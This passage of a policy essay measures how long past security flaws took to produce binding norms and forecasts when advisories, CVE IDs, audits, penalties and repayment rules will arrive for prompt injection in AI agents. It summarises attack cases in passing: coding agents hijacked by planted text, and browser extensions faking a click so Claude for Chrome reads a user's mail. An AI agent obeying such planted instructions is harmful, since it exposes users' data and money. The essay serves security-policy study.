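Looser definitions would change some rows of the table. Visa's own rules for merchants took effect in 2001, three years before the joint standard. Ofcom's 2025 ban is binding, but it covers only the leasing of network addresses in one country. Microsoft's block on macros doesn't count as a binding duty because customers can switch it off.

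### Median delays

The next table gives the years from the first demonstration to each marker, rounded to whole years. If only the year of an event is known, the calculation uses the middle of that year. A plus sign marks a case that had not reached the marker by December 2026. The median is the delay by which at least half of the cases had reached the marker.

| Marker | Patchable flaws | Median | Unpatchable flaws | Median |
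|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 0, 3, 5, 11, 14, 26 | 5 | 3, 7, 28+ | 7 |
| Common practice | 5–10, 13, 22–32 | 13 | 3–6, 11–17, 18+, 23 | 11–17 |
| Binding duty | 1, 5, 6, 14, 15, 38+ | 6 | 8, 11, 18+, 28+ | 11 |

These cases are too few to show whether a binding duty takes longer for unpatchable flaws than for patchable ones. The median time is nearly twice as long for unpatchable flaws, but only if breach notification is counted among the patchable ones. Breach notification applies however the thieves got the data, so there is a good argument for leaving it out. Without it, the median for patchable flaws rises from 6 years to 14, which is longer than the median for unpatchable flaws. Two of the four unpatchable flaws still have no binding duty, compared with one of the six patchable ones, but that difference is also too small to rely on.

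For patchable flaws, the binding duty appears to come before the common practice mostly because only three of the six cases have a date for common practice, and one of those is disclosure deadlines, the slowest case. Nobody seems to have measured when most device makers stopped using default passwords. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) separates the lag caused by slow observation from the lag caused by slow institutions, and proposes measuring both.

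### Counting the unfinished cases

Leaving out unfinished cases makes norms seem to form faster than they do. Seven of the ten cases reached a binding duty, after a median of 8 years. The other three still have no binding duty, and each has already gone on longer than any of those seven took.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the *Kaplan-Meier estimate*. Each time a norm arrives, we calculate the share of waiting cases whose norm did not arrive, which is 1 − d/n, where n is the number of cases waiting just before that time and d is the number whose norm arrives then. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion still waiting. An unfinished case counts in n for as long as it has been waiting, then drops out without counting as an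 arrival.

For the binding duty, the calculation goes as follows:

| Years since first demonstration | Norm that arrives | Still waiting (n) | 1 − d/n | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breach notification | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | CVE IDs | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 6 | PCI DSS | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 8 | Payment-fraud refunds | 7 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 11 | Chip cards | 6 | 5/6 | 0.50 |
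| 14 | Encrypted web traffic | 5 | 4/5 | 0.40 |
| 15 | Default passwords | 4 | 3/4 | 0.30 |

The share still waiting falls to one half after 11 years, so the median is 11 years instead of 8. After year 15 the share stays at 0.30 because the norms for SS7, macros and disclosure deadlines haven't arrived yet, though they still could. Clark and colleagues warn that the end of such a curve is often too uncertain to interpret.

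So far, simple counting would have given the same result, because the unfinished cases are also the longest. Adding Spectre, which is not among the ten, shows how the method differs. Chipmakers have had no binding duty to remove that flaw in the nine years since its publication. Spectre therefore counts as waiting when the first four norms arrive, and the share still waiting is 7/11, or 0.64. It then drops out, leaving six cases when chip cards arrive in year 11. The share becomes 7/11 × 5/6, or 0.53, and doesn't fall below one half until year 14, so adding one case moves the median three years later.

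The method assumes that a case that drops out is as likely to lead to a duty as those that remain. That is doubtful for Spectre, because Intel's customers have already lost in court. If Spectre is less likely to lead to a duty than the other cases, the true median is even longer than the estimate.

### Starting the clock at the catalyst

A legislator who first heard of default passwords because of Mirai would say that California took three years to act, not fifteen. Measuring every case from its catalyst gives these delays:

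| Case | Catalyst | Years to binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | Break-in at California's data centre, April 2002 | 1 |
| PCI DSS | Joint standard from the card companies, December 2004 | 1 |
| Default passwords | Mirai, October 2016 | 3 |
| Chip cards (US) | Card networks announce the liability shift, 2011–2012 | 4 |
| CVE IDs | Public list opens, September 1999 | 5 |
| Encrypted web traffic | Firesheep, October 2010 | 8 |
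| Payment-fraud refunds (UK) | Which? complaint, September 2016 | 8 |
| Office macros | Microsoft announces the block, February 2022 | 5+ |
| Disclosure deadlines | Google creates Project Zero, 2014 | 12+ |
| SS7 | None yet | No clock |

Leaving out SS7 lowers the median from 11 years to 5. Of the nine remaining cases, two produced norms after about a year, and one each did so after three, four and five years. The share of cases still without a norm after five years is therefore 7/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5, or 4/9, which is below one half. Treating the German bank thefts of 2017 as a catalyst for SS7 would not change the median.

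The shorter median is useful only to someone who knows that a catalyst has happened, which is much easier to tell afterwards. Someone who counted five years from one of Firesheep's forerunners in 2007 would have expected a binding duty in 2012, six years too early.

Mixing the two clocks can also make one technology look unusually slow. *Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) compares prompt injection with older failures, using four dates much like the four markers. By its account, regulators took about four and a half months to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and about four months to act after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, while prompt injection had gone more than 40 months without an enforced law by March 2026. But the aviation and nuclear cases are timed from an accident, while prompt injection is timed from its first published description, in September 2022. Grounding an aircraft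 is also an emergency order, which is usually much quicker than writing a new law.

The choice of end date can matter just as much. Wedd counts 22 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to the Dodd-Frank financial reform law, but 82 months until a central part of the reform took effect.

### Regulatory lag in other fields

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the *pacing problem*, and have discussed it much more than they have measured it. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]* found that most research covered industries that were already heavily regulated, so it made its own rough estimates of the lag: more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for hacking. The hacking estimate looks too high. By the notes' own dates, people were hacking telephone networks in the mid-1960s and Congress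 passed the main American law about twenty years later, in the mid-1980s.

Workplace safety has better data. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years to develop, and more than seven years on average. Officials and experts blamed added procedures, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. *New GAO report burdensome OSHA regulatory process costs lives*, by the Democrats on the House Education and the Workforce Committee, cites an earlier GAO finding that OSHA took twice as long as the Department of Transportation. So the delay depends partly on which institution acts.

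Responses to environmental harm often take longer. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviews 101 publications. It cites 13 years from the first scientific paper on damage to the ozone layer to a global agreement, 27 years from the discovery of acid rain in North America to the US law of 1990, and 55 to 58 years for mercury and the chemicals DDT and PCBs. The causes include disputes over evidence and opposition from industry.

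The cause of harm should be easier to establish for software than for chemicals. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* describes four cases in which scientists noticed harm to wildlife, then had to find the chemical responsible before regulators acted. Someone who shows a working attack on a program has usually identified the cause as well. But this advantage doesn't reduce industry opposition, and SS7 stayed open to attack for 18 years despite a convincing demonstration.

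In arms control, how long a norm took depends heavily on what counts as success. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) dates the first large-scale use of chemical weapons to 1915, the ban on their use to 1925 and the comprehensive convention to 1993. The lag was therefore ten years if the ban on use counts as success, or 78 if only the comprehensive convention does.

The estimates for AI are less reliable. Failure-First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, from the same project as Wedd's paper, lists 90 AI failures and gives a median of 5.6 years from documentation to enforcement. That median covers only the nine failures that had led to enforcement. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would also have included the other 81, for which enforcement had not yet happened. The project also compares its median with the one to three years it takes to approve a new type of aircraft, but regulators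 do that check before the product enters service, whereas the median measures how long they take to respond to a failure.

A shorter lag isn't always better. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who write laws for one new technology are likely to do actual harm, and describes a choice between acting without enough facts and not acting. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) focuses more on the risks of slowness. It gives examples of federal AI provisions with delays of 435 to 664 days, while less than 100 days separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.1. But model releases are a poor deadline for security rules. Prompt injection has outlasted every release so far, so a rule that limits what a misled agent can do need not become obsolete when the model changes.

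### What made norms spread faster

A *public loss* sped up norms most when legislators had a simple rule to copy. After the ChoicePoint breach, 22 states passed notification laws in 2005, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). They could copy California's law, which was already in force. The password rule that followed Mirai was just as simple.

A *gatekeeper* can impose a norm quickly once it decides to. The card companies made their joint standard binding on processors in about six months, and Google took less than two years from announcing Chrome's warnings to applying them to all unencrypted pages. But a gatekeeper may take years to decide. Microsoft controlled Office throughout the 23 years between the Melissa virus and the block on macros.

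*Inexpensive, simple remedies* made it easier to comply. The encrypted share of Firefox page loads passed half about 13 months after Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public. But the remedy has to be easy for the party that must act, and the prospect of complaints made even a change of default settings difficult for Microsoft.

*Buyer pressure* has a mixed record. The US military required CVE IDs in some security products about five years after the CVE list opened. The government also required signed statements from software vendors, but these were harder to check, and the requirement lasted less than two years.

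*Legal deadlines* speed up only the action they require. The payments regulator had 90 days to answer Which? and met that deadline by refusing its request. Mandatory refunds took almost eight more years. The federal order on encryption instead set a deadline for the change itself.

Most successful norms had more than one of these advantages, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The effect of public attention is especially hard to separate from the others. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* found that news coverage and AI regulation accelerated together, but its tests couldn't show whether attention leads to regulation or whether both rise as AI improves.

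### Large incidents that changed little

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax announced that thieves had taken the social security numbers of 145.5 million American adults. The company had failed to patch a known flaw despite government warnings. Senior members of Congress called for federal security standards, and a national breach notification law seemed likely. A year later, Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018) reported that the bills had "petered out." It also listed the attacks on Sony in 2014 and the federal Office of Personnel Management in 2015 among the events that had failed to change everything as expected.

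The Equifax breach had some effect outside Congress. New York tightened its rules for credit bureaus, and an executive at the security company McAfee said that its financial customers were spending more on security. But the Equifax theft was about a thousand times the size of ChoicePoint's and led to far less new law.

One reason may be that state notification laws already covered nearly the whole country, so Congress could do without a federal one. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, describes the state laws as effectively a nationwide rule. But they don't explain why Congress also failed to set security standards for companies such as Equifax.

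Repeated incidents don't guarantee action either. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* reports that by the 1930s there was convincing evidence that PCBs harmed workers, but that bans came only gradually in the 1970s and 1980s, after a long series of incidents.

By contrast, US regulators can respond quickly to a visible failure when they already have authority over it. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Five weeks later, on 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that paused trading in a share after a sudden price change. The shortest delay in Failure-First's data was 65 days, for a recall of Waymo's self-driving cars after a near miss with a school bus, and there too the car safety regulator already had the power to order recalls.

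Authority alone is still not enough to produce rules quickly. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but GAO reported in 2012 that the agency had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to gather.

### The norms that are missing

Norms that never formed are easy to omit from a table like this one because they usually leave no statute, launch date or anniversary article. The GAO average has the same weakness, because it covers only standards that OSHA eventually issued and excludes proposals it abandoned, even after many years.

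Other collections are biased toward slow cases. The European Environment Agency's reports on late lessons from early warnings describe dozens of hazards on which governments acted decades late, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*. The agency dates the first credible warning about asbestos, for example, to 1898. It chose its cases to learn about delay, so their average is a poor guide to how long governments usually take.

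Three of the ten security cases have no binding duty, but the selection still favours norms with a well-documented history. One obvious omission is Congress's failure to make software vendors liable for insecure products. If the table omitted five norms that had each gone more than 15 years without a binding duty, adding them would leave eight of fifteen cases without one. The median delay would then be longer than any observed so far. Nobody knows how many such norms there are.

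### What ten cases can support

Five of the ten norms became binding within 11 years. Even for a random sample of independent cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be 19 to 81 per cent. These cases weren't chosen at random, and they contain less information than ten independent ones would because several involve the same actors. Google helped to drive both disclosure deadlines and web encryption, Visa was behind both card norms, and California passed the first laws on breaches and default passwords.

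They are even weaker evidence about which traits make a norm succeed. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) examined 170 policies that began in American states, 81 of which became national. It used 40 traits, such as the type of policy and the wealth of the first states to adopt it, to predict which policies would become national. The model was right 57.3 per cent of the time, while guessing that every policy would fail was right 52.3 per cent of the time. A ranking of five catalysts based on only ten cases is therefore at best a set of reasonable guesses.

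A few cases can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. The Equifax breach shows that a huge public loss doesn't always lead to a federal law. PCI DSS became binding without a government requiring it, and the duties on chip cards and bank refunds didn't need a patch to become binding.

Connor and Clauset had more success with a simpler measure, the number of states that had already adopted a policy. For policies that did become national, this count predicted reasonably well when that would happen. The same may be true of security norms. If so, counting the companies that already follow a practice would be more useful than theorizing about which incident will make the others adopt it.

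## A forecast for AI agents, outcome by outcome

Too few companies follow the new practices for AI agents to make counting them useful yet. A forecast therefore has to start from how long older norms took and adjust for what is different about agents. It also needs a more precise question than "who will answer for agent flaws?" These five outcomes are specific enough for anyone to check on a given date:

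| Outcome | It has happened when | Markers passed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | At least four of seven vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, Cursor, Google, Meta, Microsoft including GitHub, and OpenAI) have a public policy on prompt injection reports and have published an advisory about such a flaw in their own agent within the past year | First demonstration; written rule for vendors that number their own flaws |
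| Numbering | A published count of at least 20 publicly known injection flaws without a complete fix finds that more than half have CVE IDs | First demonstration; written rule |
| Audits | A national government, one of the ten largest cyber insurers or five of the world's 500 largest companies require suppliers or users of agents to pass an independent audit against a standard for agents | First demonstration |
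| Penalties | A public authority fines a company, wins a payment from it or orders a product off the market, partly because the company left a known agent flaw uncontained | First demonstration; written rule, in the EU |
| Repayment | A law, regulation or payment network's rule is in force that by default makes vendors or deployers bear the loss when planted text makes a user's agent send or spend money | First demonstration |

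The start date for all five is September 2022, when the first public description of prompt injection appeared. One company's voluntary promise to refund its customers would not count as repayment, and a buyer's stated preference for audited products would not count as an audit requirement.

### The formula

Suppose that half of all norms of some type arrive within T years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, half of the remaining norms arrive in the next T years, which leaves a quarter still waiting after 2T years. The share still waiting after t years is 2^(−t/T), so the chance that a norm has arrived is:

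P = 1 − 2^(−kt/T)

The speed factor k allows for a technology that moves faster or slower than the older cases. At k = 2, each calendar year counts as two years of the historical record. With T = 8 and t = 3, raising k from 1 to 2 increases the chance from 23 to 41 per cent. The chance doesn't quite double because a norm can arrive only once.

The older norms that became binding took a median of eight years. Including the unfinished cases raises the median to 11 years, which is the better figure for a forecast because the new norms may also never become binding. With T = 11, the two results fall to 17 and 31 per cent.

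#### Is a constant rate realistic?

A constant rate implies that the four years already spent waiting for norms for agents don't affect the chance of one emerging now. The rate could instead rise over time, because pressure may build as statistics and complaints accumulate, as it did with British transfer scams. It could also fall, because the easiest norms tend to emerge first, so a long wait can be a sign that something is blocking the rest.

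The ten older cases allow a rough check of the formula. Nine of them still had no binding duty four years after the first demonstration, and three of those nine (33 per cent) got one within the next five years. The formula gives 27 per cent for the same period, which is reasonably close for so few cases. None of the ten norms became binding after year 15, so the rate may fall later, but the forecast ends before then, about nine years after September 2022.

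Uncertainty about the median is a much larger source of error. The confidence interval for the share of norms that become binding within 11 years ran from 19 to 81 per cent. If norms become binding at a constant rate, that range is consistent with a median of 5 to 36 years and a chance of 6 to 36 per cent within three years. A difference of five points between two outcomes therefore means very little.

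### Reasons to expect a faster pace

The institutions for recording agent flaws already exist. In 1999 Mann and Christey had to persuade toolmakers that a shared list of flaws was worth having, but today someone who finds a flaw in an agent can request a CVE ID from an established programme. Under the CVE Program's current rules, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should also assign IDs to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, and must mark the records "unsupported-when-assigned" if they cover only such products. Assigning an ID to an unfixable flaw in a new agent would extend that practice to products still on sale.

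The rules also adapted to AI fairly early. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0* (2024) barred CNAs from refusing a CVE ID solely because of the type of technology. It took effect on 8 August 2024, less than two years after prompt injection was first described.

A few vendors supply most of the widely used agents, and they are better prepared than the rest of the industry. Piao and colleagues found no way to report a flaw to 36 per cent of AI vendors, compared with only 8 per cent of those that make the models. Persuading seven companies should take less time than persuading millions of website owners to encrypt their sites.

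The evidence of harm has improved too. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) compares two editions of OWASP's report on agent security. The 2025 edition listed plausible threats. A year later, OWASP could cite CVE records, vendor advisories or breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

Finally, the EU has already set dates for its product security duties, so the uncertainty there is mostly about enforcement and possible postponement.

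### Reasons to expect a slower pace

Norms spread faster when people give up little by complying. Website owners gave up almost nothing by installing a free certificate, but containing an agent usually makes it less useful to its owner, for example because it can't send files to new addresses. Vendors that restrict their agents may also lose customers to vendors that don't.

Models change quickly, which makes their flaws hard to describe. A CVE record must name at least one affected product, using details such as its version or dates, but a vendor can change a model on its own servers without giving it a new version number. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Friday, the finder may not know whether the vendor fixed something or the model happened to give a different answer.

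The losses are spread out and often hidden. OWASP tracks 53 projects for building or running agents, and 28 of them are coding agents, which also account for most of the new attack data. The typical victim so far is therefore a software company that has lost credentials. Such a company has good reasons to keep quiet and less reason to complain to a legislator than a pensioner who has lost her savings.

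People who handle flaw reports are also overloaded. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Notes from the CVE Program's July forum record no clear consensus on how far that programme should change, and its board minutes show that its strategic planning group was still looking for a new co-chair in September.

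US politics adds further delay, since recent federal security measures have been short-lived and senators disagree about AI companies' liability.

These arguments apply most strongly to advisories, CVE IDs and audit requirements. Vendors, buyers and existing programmes can produce all three without new laws, so k should be above 1 for them. The increase should be smallest for CVE IDs, because CNAs already have a written rule for assigning them and apparently seldom use it for unfixed agent flaws. Repayment, however, needs someone with authority to write a new rule against the interests of the companies that would pay, and older norms developed slowly in that situation.

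### The estimates

The percentages below are this forecast's own estimates, rounded to the nearest five. The first figure in each pair is the chance of the outcome without a large public loss, and the second is the chance if one happens early in 2027. A loss counts as large and public if planted text misleads AI agents into causing thefts of at least $100 million or exposing at least ten million people's personal data, and an authority or the affected company confirms it.

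| Outcome | k, without / with a loss | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 4 / 6 | 20% / 30% | 55% / 70% | 70% / 85% |
| Numbering | 1.5 / 2 | 10% / 10% | 25% / 30% | 40% / 45% |
| Audits | 3 / 5 | 15% / 25% | 45% / 60% | 60% / 80% |
| Penalties | 1 in 2027, then 3 / 3 in 2027, then 5 | 5% / 15% | 35% / 55% | 55% / 75% |
| Repayment | 1 / 2 | 5% / 10% | 15% / 30% | 25% / 45% |

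The median time for the older norms falls from 11 years to 5 when measured from their catalysts, which suggests that a catalyst roughly doubles the speed. The forecasts in the table use a smaller effect for most outcomes, because historians tend to call an event a catalyst only if something followed it, and sometimes little does, as after the Equifax breach.

A later loss would have less time to take effect. If it came at the end of 2028, for example, repayment would have two years at k = 1 and three at k = 2, which count as eight historical years. The chance of repayment by the end of 2031 would be 40 per cent, between the two figures in the table.

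#### Advisories

Vendors have nearly met the first half of this outcome. Piao and colleagues identified nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as active supporters of AI flaw reports. All nine clearly explain which AI products researchers may test, and most also describe the types of flaw they accept. Of all the policies that mention AI, 65 per cent give a timeline for responding, compared with 31 per cent of other policies.

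Publishing advisories is the harder part. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies whose coding agents Guan hijacked published one, so people using older versions had no warning.

The CVE Program's rules should gradually make it harder for vendors to stay silent about flaws. A vendor that assigns its own CVE IDs must have a public advisory page that people can read without logging in. It must also publish the full record within 72 hours of making an ID public. But these duties begin only once the vendor assigns an ID, so it can still avoid them by deciding that the flaw isn't a vulnerability.

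Higher bounties are weaker evidence. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new maximum is for exceptional critical findings. The money will attract skilled researchers, but a vendor can pay them generously without publishing anything.

Advisories from four vendors would be enough, and each vendor could publish one tomorrow without anyone's permission. That justifies a speed factor of 4, the highest in the table when no loss has occurred.

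#### Numbering

CNAs *should* assign CVE IDs to flaws that have no fix, but they don't have to. The CVE board's September plan to make separate IDs compulsory shows the board is willing to tighten its rules, but it has announced no similar change for unfixed flaws.

Vendors also have a new reason to refuse to assign CVE IDs. A vendor that assigns one to an unfixed flaw in its own agent could be creating evidence, under the EU's rules, that it sold a product with a known vulnerability. The CVE Program can overrule a refusal once the flaw is public, but it would then rely on a CNA of last resort. Those CNAs depend on vendors for technical knowledge and already have growing queues.

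More organisations are becoming CNAs, though this doesn't always help. TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance can now assign CVE IDs, but at first only for flaws in its own software tools.

If a fix removes only part of the danger, a CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability and give it its own ID. A vendor that makes an attack rarer without stopping it could use this rule to tell customers what they still need to contain.

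Even if numbering became routine, someone would have to read the records individually to prove it, because searching for CWE-1427, the number for the general weakness, would miss some cases. According to its entry, as GCVE reproduces it, injection through outside material may have a different root cause and so belong under another number. The outcome qualifies as reached only when someone publishes a count.

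A large loss has little effect on this estimate, because CNAs already have the authority and the written rule, and a theft would not give them more staff.

#### Audits

This outcome needs only one government or one big insurer. Contracts can take effect quickly, as the card companies' joint standard did, and buyers of agents can choose from existing standards, including AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's programme.

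The main reason not to set k higher than 3 is that the federal attestation rule was short-lived. An audit is stronger evidence than a vendor's signature, but it costs more, and a certificate may be weak evidence about an agent whose model changes the following month.

A large loss would matter more here than for numbering, because an insurer that had paid claims would want proof of better security before renewing policies. The insurer might instead exclude agents from its cover, which would protect it without creating a duty for anyone.

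#### Penalties

The legal calendar matters most for this outcome. A regulator has to rely on older and more general powers until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin. The estimate without a large loss therefore uses k = 1 for 2027 and k = 3 from 2028. By the end of 2029, that makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 historical years:

P = 1 − 2^(−7/11) = 36 per cent

A binding law doesn't make a penalty certain. An authority has to find a suitable case, show that the act covers the agent and decide that the vendor's safeguards were inadequate. Investigations can take years, so a violation in early 2028 might not lead to a fine until 2030. Most existing products will also be exempt at first.

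Regulators can act sooner after a visible loss. The US Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to reach a settlement with ChoicePoint 11 months after the company began notifying victims. The forecast therefore triples k for 2027 if a large loss occurs, the biggest increase in the table.

#### Repayment

No current rule specifies who must repay a user whose agent was tricked by planted text into sending money to a thief. Britain's refund rule for transfer scams took eight years, even with a consumer group campaigning for it. Users of agents have no comparable campaign yet, and vendors, deployers and payment firms can each blame the others.

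A payment network could move faster than a legislature. Card networks shifted the cost of counterfeit cards by contract, and they could shift the cost of disputed purchases by agents the same way. They would have a reason to if these disputes became expensive for the banks that issue cards.

Some deployers may cover victims' losses without any new rule. A bank whose agent loses its customers' money may refund them to keep their business. Such refunds would help the victims but would not count here, because the bank could stop offering them.

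### Published forecasts

The best-known published forecasts come from the research firm Gartner and concern attacks and spending rather than duties:

- In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of enterprises would use AI security platforms by 2028.
- In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that 25 per cent of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 per cent in 2025.
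- In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit prompt injection or weak access controls.

In an older, more dramatic forecast, Gartner expected the abuse of AI agents to cause 25 per cent of enterprise breaches by 2028, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024).

Gartner advises companies on what technology to buy, so it benefits when they take such risks seriously. Its predictions come without probabilities, which makes them hard to score, but they are still useful. The August prediction assumes, like the estimates above, that prompt injection will remain a practical problem for at least three more years. The April prediction is of many small incidents, which would probably produce less new law than one large theft.

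Gartner also expects spending on AI security to rise from $4.8 billion in 2027 to almost $7.7 billion in 2028. This could slow the transfer of responsibility to vendors, because customers who buy their own protection have less reason to demand it from them. It could also speed up the transfer, since customers who pay more and more to protect themselves from flaws in a vendor's product may eventually ask for a discount or a guarantee.

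### Could better models remove the flaw first?

AI can change a great deal in five years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that this length had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

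If that pace lasted, there would be about 17 doublings in five years, an increase of roughly 100,000 times. Models could then complete tasks that would take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work. It would be unwise to rely on that number, but even a small fraction of such progress could change what agents do and how people attack them before a typical security norm has time to form.

The optimistic argument is that better AI will help researchers find a model design that separates instructions from data. David C's pessimism about a complete fix applies to language models as they work now. AI could also make containment easier by writing and testing the detailed permissions that designs such as CaMeL need. Containment might then spread among agents, as encryption spread across the web once certificates were free.

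But a more capable model isn't automatically harder to mislead, and training on more attacks can backfire, as Zorz reported. Attackers will have better models too. And people give capable agents more access, so a rare failure can do more damage.

Some agent flaws also lie outside the model. In July the security firm Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's mail, documents and calendar. According to Constantin, Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting some built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked. Manifold rated the flaw high, or critical if the user had let the agent act without asking. A model that never obeyed planted text would not have prevented this, because the extension's ordinary code accepted the false click.

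One test of a real solution would be a three-month public contest, with a prize of at least $1 million, in which nobody hijacks a leading general-purpose agent. The chance that some vendor's agent passes this test is perhaps 15 per cent by the end of 2029 and 30 per cent by the end of 2031. These are rough judgements and don't come from the formula.

Success would affect the five outcomes differently. Advisories and CVE IDs for injection flaws might never become routine, because there would be fewer new flaws to report. Penalties could become more likely, since a company that kept using an older, vulnerable model could no longer argue that no fix existed. SQL injection remained common for years after developers knew how to prevent it, and companies may be just as slow to replace agents that seem to work.

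### Signs to watch

A clear sign from the middle column of the table below would justify raising that outcome's k by about half, and one from the right-hand column would justify lowering it by about a third. For numbering without a large loss, the estimate for the end of 2029 would rise from 25 per cent to about 35 per cent, or fall to about 15 per cent.

| Outcome | Signs that should raise the estimate | Signs that should lower it |
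|---|---|---|
| Advisories | A leading vendor publishes an advisory for an injection flaw it has only partly fixed | More vendors stop accepting reports, or again pay for a hijack without warning users |
| Numbering | The CVE Program publishes its AI playbook, or overrules an AI vendor that refused an ID | CNAs reject most requests for unfixed agent flaws, or mark the records as disputed |
| Audits | A large bank or government programme names an agent standard in its contracts | Insurers exclude agents from their policies instead of asking for audits |
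| Penalties | An EU authority publicly investigates an agent's safeguards | The EU postpones the December 2027 date, or accepts a warning to users as sufficient |
| Repayment | An official body starts counting money lost through agents, or a card network writes rules for disputed purchases by agents | Courts accept a user's click on "approve" as proof of consent, even when planted text misled the agent |

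The playbook is a particularly useful sign because a draft already exists. Members of the CVE Program's board also supported publishing examples of how to assign IDs. One example of an agent flaw with no fix would show hundreds of CNAs how to apply a rule they already have.

Official statistics may matter more for repayment than any single theft. A lack of them helped delay Britain's refund rule. If banks record payments by hijacked agents as ordinary purchases that customers approved, the losses could grow for years without appearing in any total.
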